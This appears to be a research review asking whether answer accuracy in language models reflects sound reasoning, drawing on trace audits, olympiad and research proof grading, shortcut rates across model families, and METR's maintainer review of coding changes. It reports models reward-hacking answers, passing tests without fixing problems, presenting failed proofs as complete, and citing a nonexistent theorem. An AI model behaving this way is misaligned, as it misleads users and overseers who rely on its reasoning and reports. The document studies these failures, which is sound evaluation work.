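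Uesato and colleagues didn't report how often the first model made reasoning errors before its training, so the comparison can't show that rewarding answers made its reasoning worse. The last two rows compare error rates before and after training. The error rate rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which wasn't statistically significant, and fell from 4.4% to 3.7% when a second model helped choose among the 96 solutions. Training therefore failed to improve the reasoning, but these results don't show that it made the reasoning worse. Sound accuracy rose slightly, from about 69% to 70%, because the model answered more questions correctly.

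A model trained on answer rewards does better than its untrained version on a single attempt, but if both get many attempts, the untrained model often catches up in the number of problems it solves at least once. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. In response to this puzzling result, Wen and colleagues tracked the sound share during training.

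To test this, Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that a model judge accepted. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on maths problems with whole-number answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

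They also repeated the training and checked the model's solutions along the way. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly but steadily from the earliest steps, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

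Even with that last result, sound accuracy may have grown by a larger factor than accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rises from 50% to 60%, sound accuracy rises from 10% to 36%. That is a 3.6-fold increase, compared with 3-fold for accuracy, even though the gap between the two widens from 10 to 24 percentage points.

The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. They didn't report its error rates at each stage of training, so part of the rise could come from the judge missing more errors as the traces became more polished.

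In the logic experiment in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, the model was trained on answers alone, yet 94.6% of the steps in its correct solutions were valid, as described earlier. The task leaves little room for luck, which means a low β in the theorem's notation. Each problem has four candidate conclusions, and only one follows from the given facts. A program creates the other three by building a valid proof and then removing or reversing one randomly chosen premise. A model can't easily find the gap without searching for each proof, and a guess succeeds only a quarter of the time.

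Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these problems from 34% to 90%, and its average response grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600. When the reward was random or depended only on the format of the answer, accuracy barely changed and responses became shorter. The improvement therefore depended on checking the answers. The 94.6% is a high level of validity, but nobody audited the model's steps before training, so it is unknown whether validity rose.

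### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace can lose its influence on the answer even if its steps stay valid. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a trace short and making the model answer immediately. If the model is already as likely to give its final answer after a few words as after the whole trace, the rest of the trace made little difference. Their score is

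causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>T</sub>)

where T is the number of tokens in the trace and p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the model's answer after the first *k* of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. A score of zero means that the trace had no effect on the probability of the answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as small sudoku puzzles, rotating a grid of numbers and sorting words. Training generally raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. They measured the same model before and after training, so the decline is real. In an extreme case, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace for a number puzzle, copying the words from the prompt's instructions.

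They then trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it write a trace. On tasks where the original traces had ended up with little influence and little useful content, answering directly worked about as well, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the model trained with a trace was 18 points more accurate. A reward for correct answers doesn't favor better traces when the model doesn't need them.

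The result can reverse on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51. This fits the argument by Nwadike and colleagues that models need written steps for long computations. The decline on easy puzzles is therefore weak evidence about training on problems that a model can't solve without written steps.

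An example from the MATH experiment shows that reasoning with greater causal importance isn't necessarily valid. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. Anyone who followed the model's calculation would reach the right answer even though the shape is wrong.

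Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning traces have more flaws when the model settles on its answer from the beginning, which they call premature confidence. They stopped traces at regular intervals, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the final one. Among correct answers to a set of commonsense questions, a model judge found a flaw in 12.5% of traces with premature confidence and 3.7% of the others, so premature confidence is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a trace is flawed. The link was weaker on other subjects. Counting all answers, traces with premature confidence had 2.8 times as many flaws on the commonsense questions but only 1.1 times as many on graduate-level science.

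The same paper reports that larger Qwen3 models committed to answers earlier, even before any reinforcement learning. If newer models' answers depend less on their traces, answer-based training may not be the only cause. The same questions may also be easier for larger models.

These experiments come closest to a collapse in validity in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 467 + 524 − 55 = 936). At some points in training, Qwen2.5-3B stopped explaining and wrote only the equation. When Gai and colleagues asked one such version to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems and made 169 reasoning errors. A version that had kept writing explanations solved 98 and made two errors. However, this compares two trained versions rather than one model before and after training. The first version also had to work in a format it had stopped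 using, and some of its errors were probably in solutions that reached wrong answers.

These results help explain why researchers disagree about whether to treat traces as reasoning. Wen and colleagues treat a trace as an argument that can be right or wrong, while Yu and colleagues suspect that some traces are explanations added after the fact or by-products of training. Both can be right, since the test without traces shows that only some tasks depend on the written steps. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network. A trace that doesn't reflect this internal reasoning would be unfaithful, but it could still be valid.

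### Can a weaker model follow the trace?

A valid argument may still be hard to follow if it skips steps or leaves out information. Yu and colleagues tested one aspect of this by deleting the final answer from each trace and asking GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without. A trace passes if both attempts give the same answer. Training lowered the pass rate on 17 of the 40 tasks, so the traces for those tasks became less complete. The pass rate tended to rise on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

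This test can fail a trace that most readers would find clear. In one sample, the model's plan is to find the nearest zero to each cell of a grid and calculate the distance. The plan is correct, but nobody could finish the calculation without seeing the grid. A lower pass rate shows that the traces are less self-contained, but their steps may still be correct.

As noted earlier, Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to write less helpful traces. They gave weaker models the question and part of a trace, using only traces with correct answers from problems that all the stronger models had solved. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces ranked 11th for helpfulness. Trace length doesn't explain the pattern, since the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness barely changed when they controlled for it.

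Three model families in the study appear in two sizes, and in each family the more accurate model's traces ranked one or two places lower, a small but consistent difference. The study compares finished models and doesn't follow them through training, so it can't show that answer rewards made their traces harder to use.

### Rewarding better reasoning

One remedy is to train a second model, called a reward model, to score partial solutions, and then reward the first model for high scores. Uesato and colleagues tried this with two kinds of labels. For one, people marked whether the steps so far were correct. For the other, every step in a solution got the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right.

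Surprisingly, answer labels worked about as well as human step labels, which are more expensive. After the model had learned from worked solutions, 3.8% of its correct answers contained reasoning errors when it was trained with step labels, and 3.4% when it was trained with answer labels. For a model that had never trained on worked solutions, using a reward model trained on answer labels, instead of rewarding correct answers directly, cut the error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%.

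The reward model trained on answers seems to have learned to check steps. Its judgements agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in subjects where bad reasoning more often produces good results.

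Yu and colleagues improved traces on eight tasks where the trace had little influence or useful content. They had o3-mini write worked solutions, and trained the model to imitate 64 of them before training it on answers. With this step, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. The pass rate on the test with GPT-4o-mini ended at about 65% instead of under 10%. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% to at least 50%.

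Adding either score directly to the reward raised both scores without reducing accuracy, but neither score measures validity. One model's trace became more concrete after this training but was still unsound. The model calculated that two options each needed ten swaps, then gave the minimum as −1 on the grounds that the options were equal.

Gai and colleagues instead discouraged the model from settling on an answer too early. They measured how often it could give the correct answer at six points in the trace, from beginning to end, and multiplied these success rates by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. They then subtracted the sum from the trace's advantage. If the success rate is the same throughout, the sum is zero and the advantage doesn't change. If it rises evenly from 0 to 100%, the sum is −0.7, so the advantage rises by 0.7.

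| Task and model | Accuracy, answer reward only | Accuracy, new reward | Flawed share of correct answers, answer reward only | Flawed share, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| Easy Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| Science questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% | 58.3% | 43.4% |

Some of the gain on hard Countdown came from partial credit, because the new reward also helps traces that reach the correct answer but don't end with it. When Gai and colleagues applied the change only to traces with correct final answers, accuracy still rose by 24 points. Bad explanations also matter unusually little in Countdown, since anyone can check the final equation without reading the trace. The science questions are closer to cases where a user would need the reasoning, and more than two fifths of the correct answers to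 them still had flawed reasoning.

Mei and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the reward. During training, they put a stronger model's worked solution before each problem, which they argue gives more weight to traces that would themselves make good examples. They removed these solutions at test time. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 2.5 points higher than with the same training without worked solutions, rising from 53.9% to 56.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 67.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A model judge also rated the reasoning higher. The gain over the best competing method was smaller, at 0.7 and 0.5 points, and part of it may come simply from seeing a stronger model's work.

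Training a model to write valid steps can improve its reasoning on the training task but lower its scores on other tasks. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, one copy of a model learned by imitating correct proofs, and another learned from rewards for its answers. The first copy's steps were 98.2% valid, compared with 94.6% for the second. But the first copy's average score on eight other maths and science benchmarks fell from 49% to 24%, while the second's rose to 56%.

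Better training could also make accuracy understate progress. On easy Countdown, the reward designed by Gai and colleagues raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but it raised the share of answers that were correct and had no detected flaw by almost 9 points, from about 70% to 79%.

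## Has sound mathematical reasoning kept pace with answer accuracy?

On olympiad problems, proof scores have risen faster than answer accuracy since early 2025, and the best models now score about the same on both. The best systems have also improved on research problems, but a model with a high answer score on these problems may still be unable to write a correct proof.

Proofs are useful for tracking whether mathematical reasoning is sound because graders mark the reasoning, so a lucky guess at the final number earns few points or none.

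### Two olympiads, a year apart

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks leading high-school students for full proofs to six problems, each worth seven points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to 11 reasoning models, with four attempts at each problem. The four markers had all reached at least the final stage of selection for a national olympiad team. Two markers graded each problem independently, using a scheme written in advance.

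Seven of the 11 models scored under 5% on the USAMO, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, o3 22% and o4-mini 19%, mostly from the two easiest problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025 reached 30%. By then, leading models were matching top human contestants on the AIME, the answer-only qualifying contest for the USAMO.

The markers also recorded the first error in each solution, most often flawed logic. o3-mini tended to skip essential steps by calling them trivial. Many models checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern continued, which often works when only a number is needed. In one attempt, QwQ correctly found that every even number met the problem's condition, but boxed only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a boxed answer.

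A year later, the scores were much higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, losing 8 of 168 points over four attempts at each problem. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%.

The marking had changed too. Models did the first round:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions. MathArena's team found several of the drafts too rigid and revised most of them heavily.
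2. Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format without changing the mathematics.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the proof. If their scores were close, the lowest one counted. If not, each judge read all three evaluations and marked again, and the lowest of the new scores counted.
4. Members of the team then reviewed every solution by hand, with the judges' explanations to help them.

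The human review was least thorough on the two geometry problems, where many models wrote pages of algebra. The reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every error, so a mistake that all three missed would not have lowered a model's score. But even if GPT-5.4 deserved no points for geometry, it would still have scored at least 62%.

Human review barely changed the jury's marks, raising Gemini's score from 73.8% to 74.4% and Claude's from 46.4% to 47.0%. The reviewers had read the judges' explanations, so this isn't an independent check. A better check comes from the 2025 Putnam competition, a proof contest for undergraduates, whose organisers marked AI solutions with the same rubrics and graders they used for students. A DeepSeek model in a system that checked and revised its proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

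Some models have since earned perfect scores on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding-tool company Cline, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earned all 42 points on the 2026 problems under blind grading. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, scored 30, one point above the gold medal cutoff.

The proof scores of early 2025 may have understated how close models were to this level. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* recalls its author's prediction after the 2025 USAMO that minor improvements could probably get models such as o3-mini to solve many of the problems, because they already seemed to have much of what they needed. If that is right, part of the later rise came from models learning to turn ideas they already had into complete proofs, which can happen much faster than a forecaster would expect from a score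 of 5%.

The scores also depend on whether the models could have seen the problems. Petrov and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the 2025 problems were public, but *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. If *Beyond Benchmarks* is right, the model that scored 25% could have seen the problems. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, also came out after its contest.

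GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the 2026 AIME and on a similar answer-only tournament, where leading models had little room left to improve. Proof scores rose from under 30% to 98% in about a year. A forecaster who followed only answer accuracy would have underestimated how quickly sound reasoning improved in the best models at this level. The original gap between answer and proof scores is harder to interpret, because USAMO problems require proofs and are also harder than AIME problems.

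### Similar answers, different proofs

Answer scores are still an uneven guide to how well other models write proofs. The table shows MathArena's results for seven models.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
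| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The model rankings on answers and on proofs mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the gaps between models differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on answers and 21 points behind it on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on answers but lower than both on proofs.

With only six problems, each is worth about 17 points, so a 21-point difference is little more than one problem. MathArena's team warns against using such small contests to compare individual models. These contests are better evidence about the field as a whole, where the change since 2025 is far too large to come from one or two problems.

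### Unpublished research problems

Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead uses problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have proofs but haven't published them, so a model can't look them up.

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organisers published ten problems and gave everyone a week to try them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) covers the outcome. This batch can't serve as a baseline because the organisers didn't grade the solutions or verify how much human help went into them.

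In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could judge it essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. The first two verdicts counted as a pass.

A flawed proof passed if it needed only minor revisions. Referees counted an error as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix. A correct proof passed no matter how badly it was written or referenced.

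By this standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. The best system was ProofCouncil, built by a team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It is a harness, software that calls models many times and has them check and improve the work. Six of its solutions passed, and it produced nothing for a seventh problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. Tested alone, its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, produced five passing solutions, including a flawless one to that seventh problem.

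This probably helps explain why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven", although the article attributes the uncertainty to borderline verdicts. One of ProofCouncil's more unusual passes was on a problem that asks for which probabilities an inequality always holds. Even the people who contributed the problem have only a partial answer. ProofCouncil settled some cases correctly but missed the main idea of the human solution, a connection to a known conjecture.

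The failures show why such proofs need expert graders. Referees often found that solutions covered routine parts in great detail but skimmed over the hardest step. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem. The rest of the argument follows from that theorem, so a grader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong. On another problem, the same model used a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have trouble spotting that error.

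### From June to October

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on 14 October. The batch tested five systems on ten new problems, again with 30 expert reviewers, who this time scored correctness separately from writing and citations. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that submitted nothing got zero, which could be higher than the score for a bad proof. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

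| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege withheld five solutions and submitted five, three of which were correct. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. In June, no system had made substantial progress on the geometry problem, and two other problems had no passing solution.

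First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each rose by two problems, which implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil. Even a rise from six to nine is weak evidence by itself. If ProofCouncil's 15 successes were scattered at random over the 20 problems, October would be at least three ahead about 15% of the time. The problems and the scoring rule also changed. The June set included only problems that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had all failed to solve in preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit. The June scores therefore understate how these systems would do on unfiltered research problems of the same kind.

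ProofCouncil's score also reflects both better models and extra checking, so the fairest comparison is between OpenAI's models without an outside harness. They went from solving five problems to solving seven, while the cost of a full run fell from $117 to $36. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. A harness doesn't always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone.

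The right figure for a forecast depends on whether the extra checking would be available. A well-funded mathematics group could pay for ProofCouncil, so nine out of ten is the relevant figure for that group. Someone who sends the same problem to a model once should expect something closer to seven.

### Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5

The last row of the table is surprising because Kimi K3 does so well on final answers. In the audit by Ren and colleagues, its answer accuracy was about a point below GPT-5.5's, and it ranked first among the 11 models once hacked answers were removed.

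But in First Proof, every submission from the system built on Kimi K3 contained major errors. The submissions cost about $2,000 in total. Reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from the same generation as GPT-5.5, had passed half of the June problems.

Two models can therefore have similar answer accuracy but differ widely on long proofs, and correcting the answers for shortcuts may not reveal the difference. Proof length may be one reason. Suppose one model gets each essential step right 99.5% of the time and another 98.5%. They would complete a ten-step derivation correctly 95% and 86% of the time, but a 300-step proof only 22% and 1% of the time. A test of short derivations would barely distinguish them. Research proofs may also require an idea that careful work on individual steps won't supply.

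The comparison has serious limits. The two models never faced the same First Proof problems, and the June test used the Pro version of GPT-5.5, which Scientific American describes as several models working together. Nobody tested Kimi K3 on First Proof without a harness, and the one it used, Humanize, may have hurt its performance, as MerLean seems to have done with GPT-6 Astra. Humanize also couldn't search the web, while three of the five October systems could. The first-place result in the audit is also uncertain because, as explained earlier, the judges' error rate on Kimi K3's solutions is unknown.

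Open-weight models can still write olympiad proofs. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the gold standard on the 2026 IMO problems, and Kimi K2.6, an earlier Kimi model, earned half the marks on the USAMO. Their difficulty seems to begin with research proofs. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

### Shortcuts in successive versions

Proof contests cover only mathematics, and their problems change from year to year. Ren and colleagues also tested successive versions of three model families on the same 289 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and measured how often each version took a shortcut.

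| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Solutions flagged as hacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

A single judge from outside the family scored all the versions in each row. Versions within a family are therefore comparable, but judges differ in strictness, so the table doesn't show that Gemini takes fewer shortcuts than GPT. In the GPT and Gemini families, accuracy rose as hacking fell. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that current training reduces some kinds of shortcut. Part of the decline could also be because newer models' shortcuts are harder for the judges to detect.

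Claude Opus 4.8 reversed the trend. It hacked more than Opus 4.7 according to every judge that Ren and colleagues tried, and it was less accurate. On their main set of problems, the hack rate nearly doubled, but this exaggerates the difference because the voting rules for flagging Opus 4.7 were stricter.

| Main set | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42.0% | 34.0% |
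| Correct and not hacked | 33.1% | 26.0% |
| Hacked but correct | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Hacked and wrong | 12.0% | 30.2% |

The last two rows, calculated from the published figures, show that almost all the additional hacks led to wrong answers. These earned no credit, so the gap between accuracy and derivation-adjusted accuracy stayed about the same. A rising hack rate is a bad sign for anyone who relies on the reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has become more inflated. Likewise, the falling hack rates in the other two families don't necessarily mean that accuracy has become less inflated, because they cover all solutions, not only the correct ones.

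### When a laboratory chooses what to publish

AI companies also publish proofs of open problems, but it is harder to derive a trend from these. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents new results found by an internal version of Astra. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a proof-checking language. If the Lean statements match the original problems, there is little doubt that the reasoning is sound. The results are strong evidence that a model can produce sound work on problems that experts had not solved.

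The announced solutions are much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds than of whether it can. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, so the announcement would look the same whether ten solutions came from 12 attempts or 1,000.

A company can also filter proofs before publication. If it releases only those that Lean accepts, all of its published proofs will have valid steps, even if most of the model's first drafts were wrong. This doesn't matter to a user who can apply the same filter and discard the failures. In MathArena's test of research-level statements from spring 2026, however, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable Lean proof only 17% of the time. Those problems could require thousands of lines of code, so many sound arguments would have failed the filter along with the bad ones.

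The same questions apply on a larger scale to the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. To estimate a success rate, forecasters need the number of problems attempted. To estimate what share of the results are sound, they need the proportion checked in Lean, the number later withdrawn, and the number that needed repairs. They would understate the model's ability if they counted both withdrawn and repaired proofs as failures, and overstate it if they counted neither. A withdrawn proof was unsound or didn't establish what it was supposed to, whereas a repaired one may have had only a gap that First Proof's referees would call minor.

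### What has changed since early 2025

Petrov and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models were far from rigorous reasoning at olympiad level, but that is no longer true of the best models. Guo and colleagues found that only half of the correct competition answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had sound solutions. That finding covers only those two models, so forecasters shouldn't apply it to the leading models of late 2026.

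Automatic marking has also improved. When Petrov and colleagues asked models to mark the 2025 proofs, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human markers gave them 0.9. The 2026 jury came within a percentage point of the final human marks for the three models with published comparisons. Individual judges could still be much too generous. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47% after human review, but Gemini gave them 66% and Claude itself gave them 59%. The improvement therefore came partly from combining judges and using careful marking schemes, as well as from better models.

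Overclaiming has been more persistent. In 2025 the models almost always presented their failed proofs as complete. MathArena now tests for this with BrokenArXiv, a set of false statements made by altering results from recent papers. MathArena simply asks the model to try to prove each statement. A model gets full credit for recognising that the statement is false or admitting that it can't prove it, and none for offering a proof of the statement as written.

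GPT-5.5 scored 72% on this test, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16%, and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the USAMO, where every statement contestants are told to prove is true. An olympiad score doesn't measure how a model behaves when no proof exists, and in research nobody knows in advance whether one does. The prompt probably makes the problem worse by implying that the statement is true, but researchers often ask for proofs of statements they only hope are true.

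Some systems have begun to indicate when they have not solved a problem. In June, ProofCouncil made clear that its solution to the geometry problem was incomplete, and in October Siege withheld half of its solutions when wrong ones could lose it points. Citations have also improved, though in October reviewers found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Some of the inadequate citations only fail to credit other mathematicians. But when a proof depends on a cited theorem, as in the failed geometry solution, a reader has to check the cited paper to know whether the proof holds.

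## Does software work show the same gap?

Most coding benchmarks count a model's code as correct if it passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR compared test results with experienced developers' judgments of whether the same code was good enough to use. The developers accepted far fewer changes than passed the tests. The evidence that this gap is growing is much weaker.

Expert reviewers judge the code a model writes, not its reasoning trace, so their review only resembles an audit of reasoning. A model could reason badly and still write acceptable code, or reason well and ignore the project's naming rules. The closest match to a lucky answer is a change that passes the tests without fixing the problem. Working code that is hard to read has a different kind of fault, since the reasoning behind it can still be sound, as it can in a badly written proof. The rejection rate therefore doesn't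 measure how often a model's reasoning is unsound.

### What maintainers accepted

METR's study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report or feature request and the code as it was before someone fixed the bug or added the feature. The model's change must pass tests that the model can't see.

Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems from the software projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between June 2024 and September 2025. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without knowing who or what had written it. In the main analysis, every change that failed the tests counted as rejected.

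Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR's analysts therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

On this adjusted scale, acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). The published figures imply averages of about 58% on the tests and 33% after review. The standard error leaves out uncertainty in the human baseline, which is based on only 47 changes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points.

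Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Only the first two resemble unsound reasoning, and the mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes among its work that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a way that the acceptance rate doesn't capture. Its rate was only slightly higher, but many of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would have failed the tests.

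METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompts could probably fix many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. But they were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

METR's *Research Update*, a pilot from August 2025, examined how much repair such changes need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to use, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, but only one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing change, compared with 1.3 hours for the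 original developers to do an average task from scratch. Four changes are too few to estimate how often passing changes are ready to use, since even if half were, a sample of four would include none one time in 16.

### Is the gap growing?

In the March 2026 study, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. The difference also depends heavily on which data are included.

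| Data | Average gap (points) | How much more slowly acceptance grew (points a year) | Standard error of the growth difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

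The average gap is large in every row, but the estimated difference in growth is not stable. Restricting the sample to models that led the field at their release removes only GPT-5, whose code quality was worse than the Claude models', but cuts the estimate by more than half. With a standard error of 12.1, the true difference could be anywhere from about −20 to +28 points a year, so this check doesn't show that the two rates grew equally either. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

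The adjusted estimate is fairer, although the unadjusted one is statistically the strongest for the full sample. The unadjusted estimate compares tests that human-written changes pass 100% of the time with a review that they pass only 68% of the time. Even a real difference in points wouldn't prove that passing changes were getting worse, because accepted work would grow more slowly than passing work even if maintainers accepted a constant share of passing changes.

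Time horizons show a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when passing the tests counted as success, and about 8 minutes when a maintainer also had to accept the change. METR considers the difference in level robust, but not the difference in trend. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to +2 months. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so these horizons rely on extrapolation.

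Some readers of the study disputed whether acceptance had improved. One critic left out each model in turn and predicted its acceptance rate from the other four. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a steadily rising line and 0.0117 for a single jump followed by a plateau. The critic concluded that models hadn't become better at programming for over a year.

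Five data points can't support that conclusion. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet means extending a line back eight months from four models released within seven months of each other, so small errors in those four rates produce a large error in the prediction. The flat line that did best in the test also implies no improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the study describes that improvement as large.

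Other readers objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before the releases of late 2025, which many developers considered a big step. The objection is fair, but developers' impressions are no substitute for the missing acceptance rates.

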